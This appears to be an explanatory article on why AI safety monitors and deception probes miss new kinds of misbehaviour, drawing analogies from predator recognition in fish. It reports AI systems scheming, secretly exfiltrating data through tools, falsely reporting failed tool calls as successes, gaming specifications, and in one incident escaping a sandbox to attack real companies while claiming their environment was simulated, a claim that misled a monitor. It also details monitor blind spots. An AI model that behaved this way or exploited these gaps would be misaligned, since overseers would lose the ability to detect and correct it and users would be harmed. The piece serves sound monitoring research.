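| Diet of the moon wrasse in the lesson | Species in the test | Its diet | Did trained damselfish react? |
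|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Six-bar wrasse (predator) | Fish | Yes |
| Fish | Six-bar wrasse (predator) | Squid | No |
| Fish | Blunt-headed wrasse (harmless) | Fish | Yes |
| Fish | Blunt-headed wrasse (harmless) | Squid | No |
| Squid | Six-bar wrasse (predator) | Fish | No |
| Squid | Blunt-headed wrasse (harmless) | Squid | Yes |

So the damselfish had learned a combination of two features. They treated a stranger as a predator only if it smelled like a relative of the moon wrasse and had eaten the same food as the moon wrasse in the lesson. The dottyback shows that diet alone was not enough. The damselfish used diet only as a detail to match and did not treat a diet of fish as a sign of danger in itself, although diet is the part of the odour that best indicates whether an animal eats fish like them.

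On a reef this works well enough, because a wrasse that smells of fish usually is a predator. It fails only when diet and danger are no longer linked, as in the experiments. The experimenters never presented the moon wrasse itself on a changed diet, so their results do not show whether damselfish would stop recognising a predator they already knew.

From the first experiment alone, we would greatly overestimate what damselfish can do, and a test of a monitor can mislead in the same way. Suppose a monitor is trained on threats that are all rude and harmless messages that are all polite. If the test messages follow the same pattern, a high score cannot show whether the monitor detects threats or rudeness. A test equivalent to Mitchell's second experiment would also include polite threats and rude but harmless messages.

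### Learning that a species is harmless

Prey also learn what they can safely ignore. An animal that repeatedly meets a new odour without anything bad happening may later fail to learn that the odour signals danger, which psychologists call latent inhibition. In one experiment that Brown and colleagues cite, crayfish smelled a new fish for two hours a day over three days, and afterwards could not learn to associate its odour with danger.

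Brown and colleagues tested whether learned safety spreads to other species, as learned danger does. They gave young trout the odour of pumpkinseed twice a day for three days, with no alarm cue. They then used alarm cue to try to teach each trout to fear one of the four predators from their first experiment. The trout did not learn to fear the pumpkinseed or the longear sunfish, even though they had never smelled the longear sunfish before the lesson. They did learn to fear rock bass and perch. Trout that had smelled only plain water beforehand learned to fear all four predators.

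*The effect of turbidity on recognition and generalization of predators and non-predators* (Chivers, Al-Batati and colleagues, 2012) found latent inhibition in minnows that saw a predator, although earlier studies had suggested that it does not happen when animals see a predator instead of smelling it. The minnows watched a brook trout in the next tank for an hour, twice a day, for three days. This interfered with later learning about brook trout and the similar-looking rainbow trout, but not about perch. When the experiment was repeated in cloudy water, the minnows were much worse at learning and generalising about both danger and safety.

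The minnow study distinguishes between animals that ignore a predator because they have learned nothing about it and animals that ignore it because they have learned it is safe. The difference is easy to miss in an ordinary test because both behave identically until someone tries to teach them that the predator is dangerous. An animal that knows nothing about the predator should learn from one lesson, but one that has learned it is safe may not. In another experiment, damselfish that had learned a predator was safe came to recognise it as dangerous after several lessons.

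A guard model might likewise give a new kind of misbehaviour a low score because its training data included nothing similar, or because it included similar conversations labelled "safe". Developers could compare how many examples the model needs to learn the new kind in each case. The findings on trout don't indicate what the result would be.

### When each kind of recognition should pay

Some prey recognise predators from birth. Brown and colleagues mention Arctic charr and chinook salmon, which react to predator odours even when raised in a hatchery. In 2007 Ferrari, Gonzalo and colleagues proposed the predator recognition continuum hypothesis to explain why species differ. Under this hypothesis, how prey recognise predators depends on how uncertain they are about which animals around them are dangerous.

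When prey face the same few predators for many generations, an inborn response to a specific cue will rarely be wrong, and the animal does not have to survive a first encounter to learn. When predators are diverse, or vary by place and year, a fixed response will often miss them, so prey should learn which species are dangerous and generalise to similar ones. How far they generalise should depend on which predators they have met locally and how dangerous those are. If a species poses a mild threat, prey should respond only to that species, but if the threat is severe, they should respond to its relatives too.

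Mitchell and colleagues use the hypothesis to explain why rats and mice avoid the urine of meat-eaters without training, while damselfish have to learn which diets indicate danger. They think diet is a more reliable sign of danger for rodents because rodents have fewer and more specialised predators than coral reef fish do. Heavy predation is not enough to produce inborn recognition, since newly settled damselfish die at an enormous rate and still have to learn to recognise their predators.

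This explanation fits the facts, but Mitchell and colleagues applied it only after the facts were known, and rodents differ from damselfish in many ways besides the number of their predators. A proper test would compare populations of the same species, some living with few kinds of predator and others with many.

### Two ways to be wrong

An animal that generalises can fail to recognise an unfamiliar predator, or it can fear a harmless relative of one it knows. The damselfish failed to recognise the dottyback, which hunts young fish on the same reefs, and the minnows failed to recognise the pike. Damselfish also feared the harmless blunt-headed wrasse. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which velvet geckos reacted to the scent of snakes that were no danger to them.

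Prey that extend learned recognition to more species ignore fewer predators but hide from more harmless animals. Let *p* be the chance that an unfamiliar animal is a predator, *M* the harm from ignoring a predator, and *F* the harm from hiding from a harmless animal. The average harm is *p* × *M* from ignoring the unfamiliar animal and (1 − *p*) × *F* from hiding. Hiding is better whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

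Suppose *M* is 19 times *F*, so that hiding pays off when *p* is above 5%. If two of a known predator's 20 close relatives are dangerous, prey that meets each of them once loses 18 *F* by always hiding and 38 *F* by ignoring them all. It should hide from the whole group, even though it will be wrong nine times out of ten. If only one of 50 more distant species is dangerous, the prey loses 49 *F* by always hiding and 19 *F* by ignoring them all, so it should ignore them, even though one will sometimes be a predator. Hiding from a harmless species or ignoring a dangerous one therefore doesn't prove that an animal has learned badly.

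Brown and colleagues add that generalising safety is riskier than generalising danger. A trout that wrongly fears a harmless fish loses some feeding time, but one that wrongly treats a predator as safe is exposed to it now and is also slower to learn from later encounters. They therefore predicted that trout would generalise learned danger more widely than learned safety. In their experiments, however, trout generalised both to the longear sunfish and neither to the rock bass. With only 10 to 12 fish in each group and one species at each distance, the experiments could have missed a modest difference.

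A test of an AI monitor needs new kinds of misbehaviour to measure how often the monitor misses them, and harmless behaviour that closely resembles the known kinds to measure false alarms. A random sample of ordinary conversations will contain few such lookalikes, so the monitor's false alarm rate on that sample may be much lower than its rate on the harmless cases it is most likely to flag.

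## How much do AI monitors miss when the misbehaviour is of a new kind?

To measure how a monitor copes with a new kind of misbehaviour, researchers need a kind that it has never trained on. Such kinds are hard to find for commercial monitors, because developers train these monitors on vast collections of known failures. Feng and colleagues point out that finding several failures that nobody has described yet would be a major project, and that developers would probably train their next models on them, so the test would soon be out of date.

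Instead, they trained their own monitors and kept seven known kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data. The benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

### How MOOD works

Anyone testing a monitor on MOOD may build it only from a pre-trained language model and the benchmark's own training data. A pre-trained model has learned to predict text but has not yet been taught how an assistant should behave. The training data are the roughly 85,000 labelled conversations described earlier and about 534,000 general examples of following instructions.

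Feng and colleagues used 2,160 harmless conversations similar to those in the training data to set their 1% threshold, then counted how many conversations of each bad type scored above it. The table shows the results for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters.

| Kind of misbehaviour | What the assistant does | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
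| Familiar | Gives harmful replies like those in the training data | 784 | 90.8% |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour | 1,499 | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user and puts their beliefs above the truth | 2,203 | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that the user has disguised | 583 | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Reveals a hidden harmful plan in its written reasoning | 1,006 | 37.1% |
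| Hidden tool use | Secretly uses a tool, for example to send user data to an outsider | 1,488 | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | Invents a tool, or reports a failed call as a success | 1,458 | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes a program with a security hole | 1,998 | 0.0% |

The guard model's recall averaged 31.3% over the seven new kinds of misbehaviour, so on average it missed more than two thirds of cases. The paper's own average, 38.8%, is higher because it includes the familiar misbehaviour. Recall on the seven new kinds ranged from zero to 83%, so their average is a poor guide to how well the model would detect an eighth kind.

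### Was every kind new?

Recall on controlling behaviour may be high partly because the training data contained examples of it (leakage). To check, Feng and colleagues gave an LLM judge a description of each kind's defining feature and had it read samples of the training and test conversations. For five of the seven kinds, the judge found the feature in at most 1.4% of the guard model's sampled training conversations. The figure was 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling behaviour, which would be about 6,600 conversations in the whole training set if the sample was typical.

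Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to errors by the judge. But controlling behaviour does overlap with ordinary bad advice. In one of their test examples, the assistant suggests that a user who wants to return something without a receipt should make a scene and claim it was a gift. The training data of a guard model trained on harmful replies could well have included something similar. Without the controlling set, average recall on new kinds of misbehaviour falls to 22.8%.

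Relying on a language model to check a benchmark is risky. Xu (2026) reports in *The Oversight Gap* that two leading LLM judges certified an earlier version of the paper's own benchmark as sound, although a simple statistical test revealed a bias that invalidated three of its findings. In MOOD, the judge found the defining feature in at least 92.8% of the test conversations of each kind, so the contrast with the training data is large. Feng and colleagues also found that the training and test conversations overlapped considerably in length and reading difficulty, so a monitor could not easily pick out the new kinds by such surface features.

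The recall figures resemble the results for minnows, which feared close relatives of a known predator more than distant ones. But the biologists knew how closely the fish were related before they ran the test. MOOD does not rank its seven kinds of misbehaviour by how close they are to the training data, and calling controlling behaviour "close" because the monitor caught it would be circular. The leakage check gives some independent evidence that controlling behaviour is close, but it does not explain why the guard model did so much better on sycophancy than on hidden tool use.

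### The kinds it almost never caught

A monitor that flagged 1% of conversations at random would have caught about 15 of the missing-tools conversations and 20 of those with insecure code. The guard model caught about nine of the missing-tools conversations and none of those with insecure code. At this threshold, it flagged these two kinds less often than it flagged ordinary harmless conversations.

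A likely reason for the result on missing tools is that every function call in the training data succeeded and was labelled "safe". The guard model may have learned to treat any conversation with a function call as harmless, as the trout learned to treat a fish as harmless after smelling it repeatedly without harm. Retraining the guard model without the function-call conversations and checking whether recall improves would test this explanation.

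Allowing more false alarms did not help much. When Feng and colleagues raised the permitted false alarm rate from 1% to 2%, average recall rose from 38.8% to 44.1%, and when they lowered it to 0.5%, recall fell to 33.7%. (These averages include the familiar misbehaviour.)

They also trained guard models of other sizes, from two families of open models. The last column of the next table averages their results over the seven new kinds only.

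| Guard model built on | Recall, familiar kind | Average recall, seven new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.6% | 21.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.9% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.6% | 28.5% |

Larger guard models did better on average, and Feng and colleagues expect the trend to continue in models larger than those tested. The gains came almost entirely from kinds of misbehaviour that the small models already caught some of the time. At every size, recall was 0.0% on insecure code, below 1% on missing tools and at most 3.1% on hidden tool use. Larger models did not always do better on the other kinds. In the Qwen family, the smallest model flagged 35.8% of the scheming conversations and the largest flagged 24.8%.

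Commercial monitors could do better or worse than these figures. They train on many more kinds of misbehaviour, which might help them with new ones, though the results were mixed when Feng and colleagues added more kinds to the training data. A failure that nobody has written about could be harder to catch than the seven kinds, which are not completely new even to MOOD's guard models because the text used in pre-training covers things like flattery and security holes. Still, the near-zero results suggest that this background knowledge alone helps a guard model little, and Feng and colleagues argue that it is mostly after pre-training that models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe.

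Much of the data is also synthetic, which may make the test too easy. In the scheming conversations, the assistant writes out its hidden goal and its plan to avoid suspicion, yet the guard model still missed 63% of them. A real system with such a goal might be less open about it.

### LLM judges on matched pairs

The guard model may flag a scheming conversation because of the harmful plan, or only because it is unusual for a reply to contain written reasoning. Harmless replies that also contain written reasoning would show which, but MOOD has none. Its only unfamiliar harmless conversations are 500 that the researchers machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of these, so it doesn't flag everything unfamiliar.

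Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, built a test with harmless counterparts throughout. It contains 3,010 cases in 1,505 pairs, and each pair has one bad and one harmless response to the same task. The bad responses fall into three categories:

- Safety and permission violations are harmful answers and insecure code.
- In the sycophancy and bias cases, a hint points to a wrong answer and the model adopts it. Yang and colleagues kept a case only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint.
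- Specification gaming means exploiting a flaw in how a task is judged instead of doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that only returns the answers its tests expect. Yang and colleagues added temptations to ordinary tasks, such as a bonus for finishing that day, and two reviewers had to agree that a response was gaming.

MOOD uses "sycophancy" to mean lavish flattery, while this benchmark uses it to mean giving up a correct answer under outside influence, so we can't infer much about how a monitor will do on one from its results on the other.

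Yang and colleagues first tried 22 general language models as judges, with written instructions and no extra training. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Judges that missed less tended to flag more harmless responses (correlation −0.54).

These results show how hard the pairs are, but not how well the judges handle new kinds of failure, because nobody outside the companies knows which of these failures were already in the models' training. Most of the 22 models were also chosen because they were cheap to run, and stronger models have appeared since.

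Changing a judge's instructions often made it flag more responses without making it better at telling misbehaviour from harmless responses. With plain instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 15% of the misbehaviour and flagged 36% of the harmless responses. When it also had to quote evidence for its verdict, it missed only 7% but flagged 58% of the harmless responses. Its ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, went from about 1.4 to 1.3.

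The evidence requirement had a different effect on other models. It improved Qwen3-14B's results, cutting misses from 30% to 20% and false alarms from 39% to 36%.

### When training raises the miss rate

Yang and colleagues then ran a training experiment that does test new kinds of misbehaviour. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with four billion parameters, on different parts of a collection of 153,581 examples. The original model, without this extra training, served as a control, like the trout that smelled a predator without any alarm cue.

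The table shows how four versions did on two kinds of bad code. The false alarm columns count the harmless counterparts each version flagged. The last column gives d′ for specification gaming, calculated from the two rates beside it.

| Training data | Insecure code missed | False alarms | Gaming in code missed | False alarms | d′ for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 29% | 49% | 35% | 0.4 |
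| Insecure code | 0% | 3% | 86% | 6% | 0.5 |
| Sycophantic answers to questions | 21% | 67% | 7% | 89% | 0.2 |
| Full set | 0% | 2% | 70% | 7% | 1.0 |

Training on insecure code eliminated the misses on insecure code, but misses on specification gaming rose from 49% to 86%. Training on the full set also increased misses on specification gaming. The full set covers safety violations in code and in answers to questions, and sycophancy in answers and in reasoning, but it contains no specification gaming, so this was a new kind of misbehaviour for every version in the table.

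The insecure code in both benchmarks comes from an earlier dataset by Betley and colleagues. MOOD's nine-billion-parameter guard model caught none of it without training on it, while a model less than half that size caught practically all of it after training. A small model can therefore detect the security holes once it has trained on examples. But some of the gain may come from quirks of the dataset, because the training and test cases share a source, although no case appears in both.

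Yang and colleagues describe the rise in missed gaming as negative transfer, meaning that learning one task harms performance on another. The false alarm rates suggest instead that the model became less likely to flag any program. After training on insecure code, it flagged far fewer programs in the gaming test, including honest ones, but its d′, which measures how well it tells gaming from honest work, barely changed. Training on the full set raised d′ from 0.4 to 1.0, but misses still increased because the model's threshold for flagging had risen so much.

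A monitor could come to flag fewer programs because known misbehaviour has become easy to recognise. Once insecure code scores far above secure code, the monitor can use a very high threshold for flagging without losing accuracy on familiar cases. A program that cheats on its tests but has no security hole may score only slightly higher than one that doesn't cheat, so it now falls below the threshold. It may also resemble the secure programs that the training data label as harmless.

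The extra misses matter to anyone who uses the model's verdicts without adjusting its threshold, but lowering the threshold could catch many of them. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a developer could lower the fully trained model's threshold until it flags 35% of honest programs, as the untrained model did. It would then miss about 29% of the gaming, compared with 49% before training. A developer who tested the model only on insecure code would see no reason to make this change, because the model already misses almost nothing there and rarely raises a false alarm.

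Training on sycophantic answers had the opposite effect. That version missed only 7% of the gaming, but it also flagged 89% of the honest programs. Across all the test categories, it flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size. After training on insecure code, it missed 90% of gaming in code, up from 43%, while its false alarms fell from 47% to 1%. By the same calculation, its d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.1. So the larger model, too, missed more because it flagged less readily, not because it lost sensitivity.

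### Missing evidence and missed evidence

A monitor can also miss misbehaviour because what it reads contains no trace of it. Xu worked out how much any monitor could achieve when it sees a single record of a system's behaviour. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad cases that a monitor flags and the share of harmless cases that it lets through. The highest possible value is

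½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the records of bad and harmless runs differ. It is 0 when the two sorts of run produce records that nobody could tell apart, and the best possible monitor then gets 50%, the same as guessing. It is 1 when the records never overlap, and a perfect monitor is then possible.

Xu applied this to artificial data leaks whose TV can be calculated exactly. At a TV of 0, nine LLM monitors did as well as any monitor could. As TV rose, the records contained more evidence, but the monitors made little use of it. At a TV of 1, a 20-line program got every case right, while the nine monitors averaged 60.9%.

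These leaks show that a monitor's poor result doesn't prove the evidence was too faint, though they don't test new kinds of misbehaviour. Similarly, in MOOD's missing-tools conversations, the text includes the error message, followed by the assistant's claim that everything worked.

### Monitors in use

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested several of its deployed monitors on records of three incidents of real misbehaviour. The models had been taking part in security exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a mistake in the set-up let them reach it, and they broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic had not built some of the monitors for this kind of failure.

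One monitor checks each action that a coding agent proposes and can block it before it happens. It would have blocked 66% of the actions in the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and 55% in the one involving Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% in a third incident with an unreleased research model. Anthropic suggests this is because the third incident looked unusually like a normal exercise, and the monitor was instructed to allow normal exercises.

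Another monitor reviews records after the event, using an LLM judge followed by a filter. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the judge treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the judge only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. The monitor would also have flagged the research model's incident, but probably only because that model wrote about the harm it had done.

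These percentages are shares of actions within one incident, so they can't be compared with MOOD's recall, which is a share of conversations. A reviewer may need only one flag to discover an incident, but a monitor that blocks 55% of an agent's actions still lets 45% go ahead. Three incidents are also too few to give a reliable rate. The misbehaviour was also not entirely new, since Anthropic had seen milder forms of it and had designed the second monitor partly to catch unusually reckless actions.

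Two other sets of monitors did better, but they had easier tasks. Anthropic's newest blocking monitors, which it had built to detect escapes of this sort, caught the behaviour reliably. Its cyberattack classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in every incident, including many from before the models had reached the internet. These classifiers were reacting to hacking in general, which the exercise called for, so their flags could not have shown when a permitted attack turned into a real one.

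## Why do monitors learn signs that do not carry over?

A monitor's training data usually fit more than one rule. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 transcripts, 200 as harmful and 800 as harmless. Every harmful one is hostile in tone, and every harmless one is calm. The rules "flag what is harmful" and "flag what is hostile" both classify all 1,000 correctly, so the labels don't determine which one the monitor learns.

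The rules give different answers only on kinds of transcript missing from the training data. One kind is polite deception, such as an assistant warmly thanking a user and lying about having backed up their files. Another is hostile but harmless text, such as an assistant writing a villain's lines for a play. The table lists every rule that fits the training data and uses only tone and harm.

| Flag a transcript if it is | Training data correct | Polite deception | Villain's lines |
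|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% | Caught | Passed |
| Hostile | 100% | Missed | False alarm |
| Harmful and hostile | 100% | Missed | Passed |
| Harmful or hostile | 100% | Caught | False alarm |

Another 100,000 transcripts from the same source would not help, because they would have the same gaps. The number of rules that fit the training data grows rapidly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, and 1,000 transcripts cover at most 1,000 of them, leaving at least 24 uncovered. A rule could either flag or not flag each uncovered combination, so at least 2²⁴ rules, about 17 million, fit the training data perfectly.

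Real training sets have gaps like this. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that in one widely used set for guard models, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labelled "harmless", so a model cannot learn from that set to distinguish refusing from being harmless.

A test can fail to show that a monitor relies on a sign that does not carry over, because the test examples may contain the same sign. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on a small language model's lies about one subject, such as history, and tested on its lies about others, such as science. The probe's AUROC was 100% for every pair of subjects. But the lies all followed one template, and according to the paper, the probe may have learned the template. A stricter test would change the format of the lies as well as their subject.

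### Why training settles on the easier rule

Suppose a probe reads ten numbers from inside a model. Nine of them are +1 when the tone is hostile and −1 when it is calm. The tenth is +1 for harm and −1 for no harm. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and training adjusts the weights to reduce errors.

In the 1,000 transcripts all ten numbers always agree, so weights that start equal stay equal. Tone gets nine tenths of the influence only because nine of the ten numbers reflect it. If each weight is 1, a hostile, harmful transcript scores +10 and a calm, harmless one scores −10. A polite deception scores −9 + 1 = −8, so the probe rates it as almost as safe as the calm, harmless transcript. Further training on these transcripts would not correct the balance, because the probe already classifies all of them correctly.

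Researchers call this shortcut learning, which *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) defines as exploiting superficial but predictive correlations. Much of the early evidence came from image classifiers that relied on an object's texture or background. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) lists similar shortcuts in language models, such as classifying a text by its length.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, looked for shortcuts in probes that detect harmful user requests. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on other requests from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two unfamiliar harmful collections. Probes on larger models did not consistently do better. In some of these experiments, the harmful collection consisted of questions and the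 harmless one of instructions, so a probe could have separated them by phrasing alone.

To see what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used a language model to make harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the altered requests. When the language model also reworded them, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also reacted to individual alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained them, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program.

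A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar collections. A classifier can therefore score high on those collections without understanding harm, though this does not prove that the probes were counting words too.

Training each probe on only two collections made shortcuts especially likely, but a probe trained on many more also did worse on unfamiliar collections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 collections of malicious and ordinary prompts, 105,000 prompts in all. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 99.6% when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. AUROC fell to 91.2% when Fomin left each collection in turn out of training and tested the probe on it. Given one malicious and one ordinary prompt, the probe then ranked them in the wrong order about 9 times in 100, up from fewer than 1 in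 200.

Fomin also checked which features the classifiers relied on, and counted a feature as a shortcut if its weight shrank sharply or changed sign when one collection was removed from the training data. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the model. Several collections contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label those prompts by recognising their source. But the gap also appeared in collections that mixed the two. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, did not close it.

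### "Safe" is a learned category too

A guard model's harmless examples can mislead it as much as its harmful ones. In MOOD's training conversations with function calls, every call succeeds and every conversation is labelled "safe". A guard model could learn from these that a conversation is safe if the assistant reports the result truthfully, or that it is safe if it contains a function call. The second rule is easier to learn because function calls have a distinctive format, whereas checking the truth requires comparing the result of the call with what the assistant says afterwards.

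The two rules give different results when a call fails and the assistant claims that it worked. Feng and colleagues conclude that the guard model follows the second rule, so it does not flag the lie. The effect could be stronger than latent inhibition, which only makes it harder to learn later that a familiar cue is dangerous. A learned sign of safety lowers the score, so it can cancel out evidence of misbehaviour elsewhere in the conversation.

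The guard model might also have missed these lies because it never learned that lying about a task counts as unsafe. A developer could check by rewriting the lies as ordinary conversation with no function calls. If the scores rose, the format probably caused the misses. If they stayed low, the guard model probably does not classify such lies as unsafe in any format.

### What the guard model's activations show

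Feng and colleagues also plotted the internal activations of their guard model built on Qwen2.5 32B for 200 conversations from each test set. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line running from safe to unsafe.

Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay along this line, although the guard model had not been trained on either kind. Feng and colleagues believe that a model can lose distinctions that do not matter in its training data. For example, a guard model whose training never requires it to distinguish dishonest flattery from sincere praise may come to represent them in the same way. The monitor can then represent a new kind of misbehaviour as if it were ordinary behaviour. They did not test this explanation, and a plot of a few directions cannot show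 differences along the thousands of others.

Even though they looked familiar, this guard model caught 56% of the sycophantic conversations and 86% of the controlling ones, presumably because many of them fell towards the unsafe end of the line. The function-call lies and the insecure code lay far from the line, and it caught less than 1% of each.

A guard model's score depends mainly on where an input's activations fall along a line from safe to unsafe. Suppose a typical safe conversation is at −2 on that line, and an insecure program is also at −2 but nine units off to one side. The program gets the same score as the safe conversation, even though its activations are unlike anything in the training data.

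### A ceiling on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on data unlike its training data. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the limit is

εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

Here *h* is the monitor's rule, *s* is the source of the training data, *t* is the new (target) data, and ε is the share of cases the rule gets wrong. The error on new data is at most the sum of the error on the training domain, a distance between the two domains, and the error of the best single rule for both.

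The training-domain error, εₛ(*h*), is high when a monitor handles even familiar cases badly. A developer can measure it with an ordinary test.

The distance term, ½*d*, depends on the rules the monitor could have learned. Any two of these rules disagree at some rate on the training domain and at some rate on the new data. The term is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of rules. It is large when rules that agree in training often disagree on the new data, as "hostile" and "harmful" do, so it covers failures caused by shortcuts.

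The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on both domains that any single rule the monitor could learn can achieve. It is large when no such rule works for both. For example, the same commands may be allowed in a security exercise but forbidden outside it, and a monitor that sees only the commands cannot tell the two cases apart. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when λ is large, we cannot expect training on the source data alone to produce a good rule for the new data. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that researchers typically assume λ is small, but warns against ignoring it.

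The proof is short. Let *h*\* be the best single rule for both domains.

1. On the new data, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two rules disagree.
2. They disagree on the new data at most ½*d* more often than on the training domain.
3. On the training domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding up these errors gives the limit, with λ as the sum of the errors that *h*\* makes in the two domains.

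The 1,000-transcript example shows why this is a ceiling and not a prediction. Suppose half the new data are polite deceptions and half are calm, harmless transcripts, and the monitor can learn only the four rules in the table. All four are perfect in training, so εₛ(*h*) is 0. "Hostile" and "harmful" always agree in training but disagree on half the new data, so ½*d* is 50%. "Harmful" is right everywhere, so λ is 0. The ceiling is therefore 50% for every rule. "Hostile" reaches it because it misses every deception, but "harmful" makes no mistakes.

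A developer also cannot calculate the ceiling before a new kind of misbehaviour appears, because estimating the distance requires samples of the new data, and λ requires correct labels for them as well. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a distance of this sort from unlabelled samples, by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The better the classifier does, the greater the distance. Fomin trained a similar classifier, which identified the collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Even with samples and labels, the ceiling may be far above the true error, and *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) calls bounds of this kind loose.

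A low upper bound on a monitor's error rate does not guarantee good recall either. If one conversation in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, a monitor that never flags anything has an error rate of only 0.1%.

### Different lies, different directions

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of a model's activations, and its score measures how far an activation lies along that direction. If a new form of deception shifts the activations in a different direction, the probe measures only a fraction of the shift, equal to the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

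The next table gives an invented example. The probe has a false alarm rate of 1% and a d′ of 4 for the lies it trained on. The new lies shift the activations just as far, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Angle between the directions | Cosine | d′ for the new lies | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 4 | 95% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 2 | 37% |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1% |

At angles beyond 90°, the new lies score lower than honest answers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes a probe that ranked some lies this way. Its AUROC was 84% when a model lied about itself in a game of persuasion, but 13% when a model denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Reversing the scores would have raised the 13% to 87% but lowered the 84% to 16%. Probes trained separately on each set of lies averaged 93%, so the activations did contain evidence of lying.

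In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 16 forms of deception, including white lies, bluffing and concealment. For each form, they gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements with an instruction either to be honest or to deceive in that way, then trained a probe to detect which instruction the model had received. They tested the probes on ten sets of the model's own replies.

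Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained with a generic instruction to deceive had an average AUROC of 68.9%. The best single probe averaged 72.1%, and using the best specialised probe for each test set raised the average to 79.7%. The last figure is inflated because they chose those probes after seeing the results. In a separate test on synthetic conversations, where they knew the form of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 forms.

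The choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the subject of the statements explained only 2.5%. This suggests that *Rift*'s probe faced an easy test, since only the subject changed. Natarajan and colleagues also found that the probes' scores for evasion, exaggeration and white lies rose and fell together, while those for counterfeiting varied separately. This suggests that some forms of deception share a direction, but correlated scores do not measure the angles between directions.

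Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, measured the angle between the directions for instructed lies and spontaneous lies (those told without instruction) in Llama 3.1 70B. The cosine was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, or angles of about 60°. Unrelated directions in such a large space would be almost exactly 90° apart. Probes trained on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 98% on instructed lies, but probes trained on instructed lies reached only 89% on spontaneous ones. This matters because instructed lies are easier to collect, while a deployed monitor has to catch spontaneous ones.

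Even a single form of deception can correspond to many directions in a model's activations. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had models argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and trained a probe to recognise these arguments. They then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until new probes did no better than chance. They found about 20 directions in a model with three billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger ones. Some of these may track features that merely accompany the wrong arguments. A probe trained on this one form of deception could use any mixture of the directions, and nobody could tell from its training data which ones also appear in other forms.

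In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe's failure to carry over from one kind of falsehood to another means that the two share no common direction in the model's activations. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations for true and false statements of five types, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and events in fiction. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, but AUROC was only about 55% on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its own answer to agree with the user.

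The angle between two probes' directions predicted almost perfectly how well one probe would do on the other's data (R² = 0.98) when the calculation gave more weight to directions along which the test data varied more. The ordinary cosine, which lacks this weighting, was a much weaker predictor (R² = 0.56). The weighting requires examples of the new kind of misbehaviour, so developers cannot use this method to predict how a probe will do on a kind nobody has seen.

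Part of the separation came from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the 70-billion-parameter model's sycophantic lies, probes for most of the other truth types had an AUROC of 74% before that training and 62% after it. A probe that carries over to a new form of lying in one version of a model may therefore fail on the next version.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the types of statement, including sycophantic lies, and it did well on every type. The model therefore had a direction common to them all, but the probes trained on a single type had not learned it.

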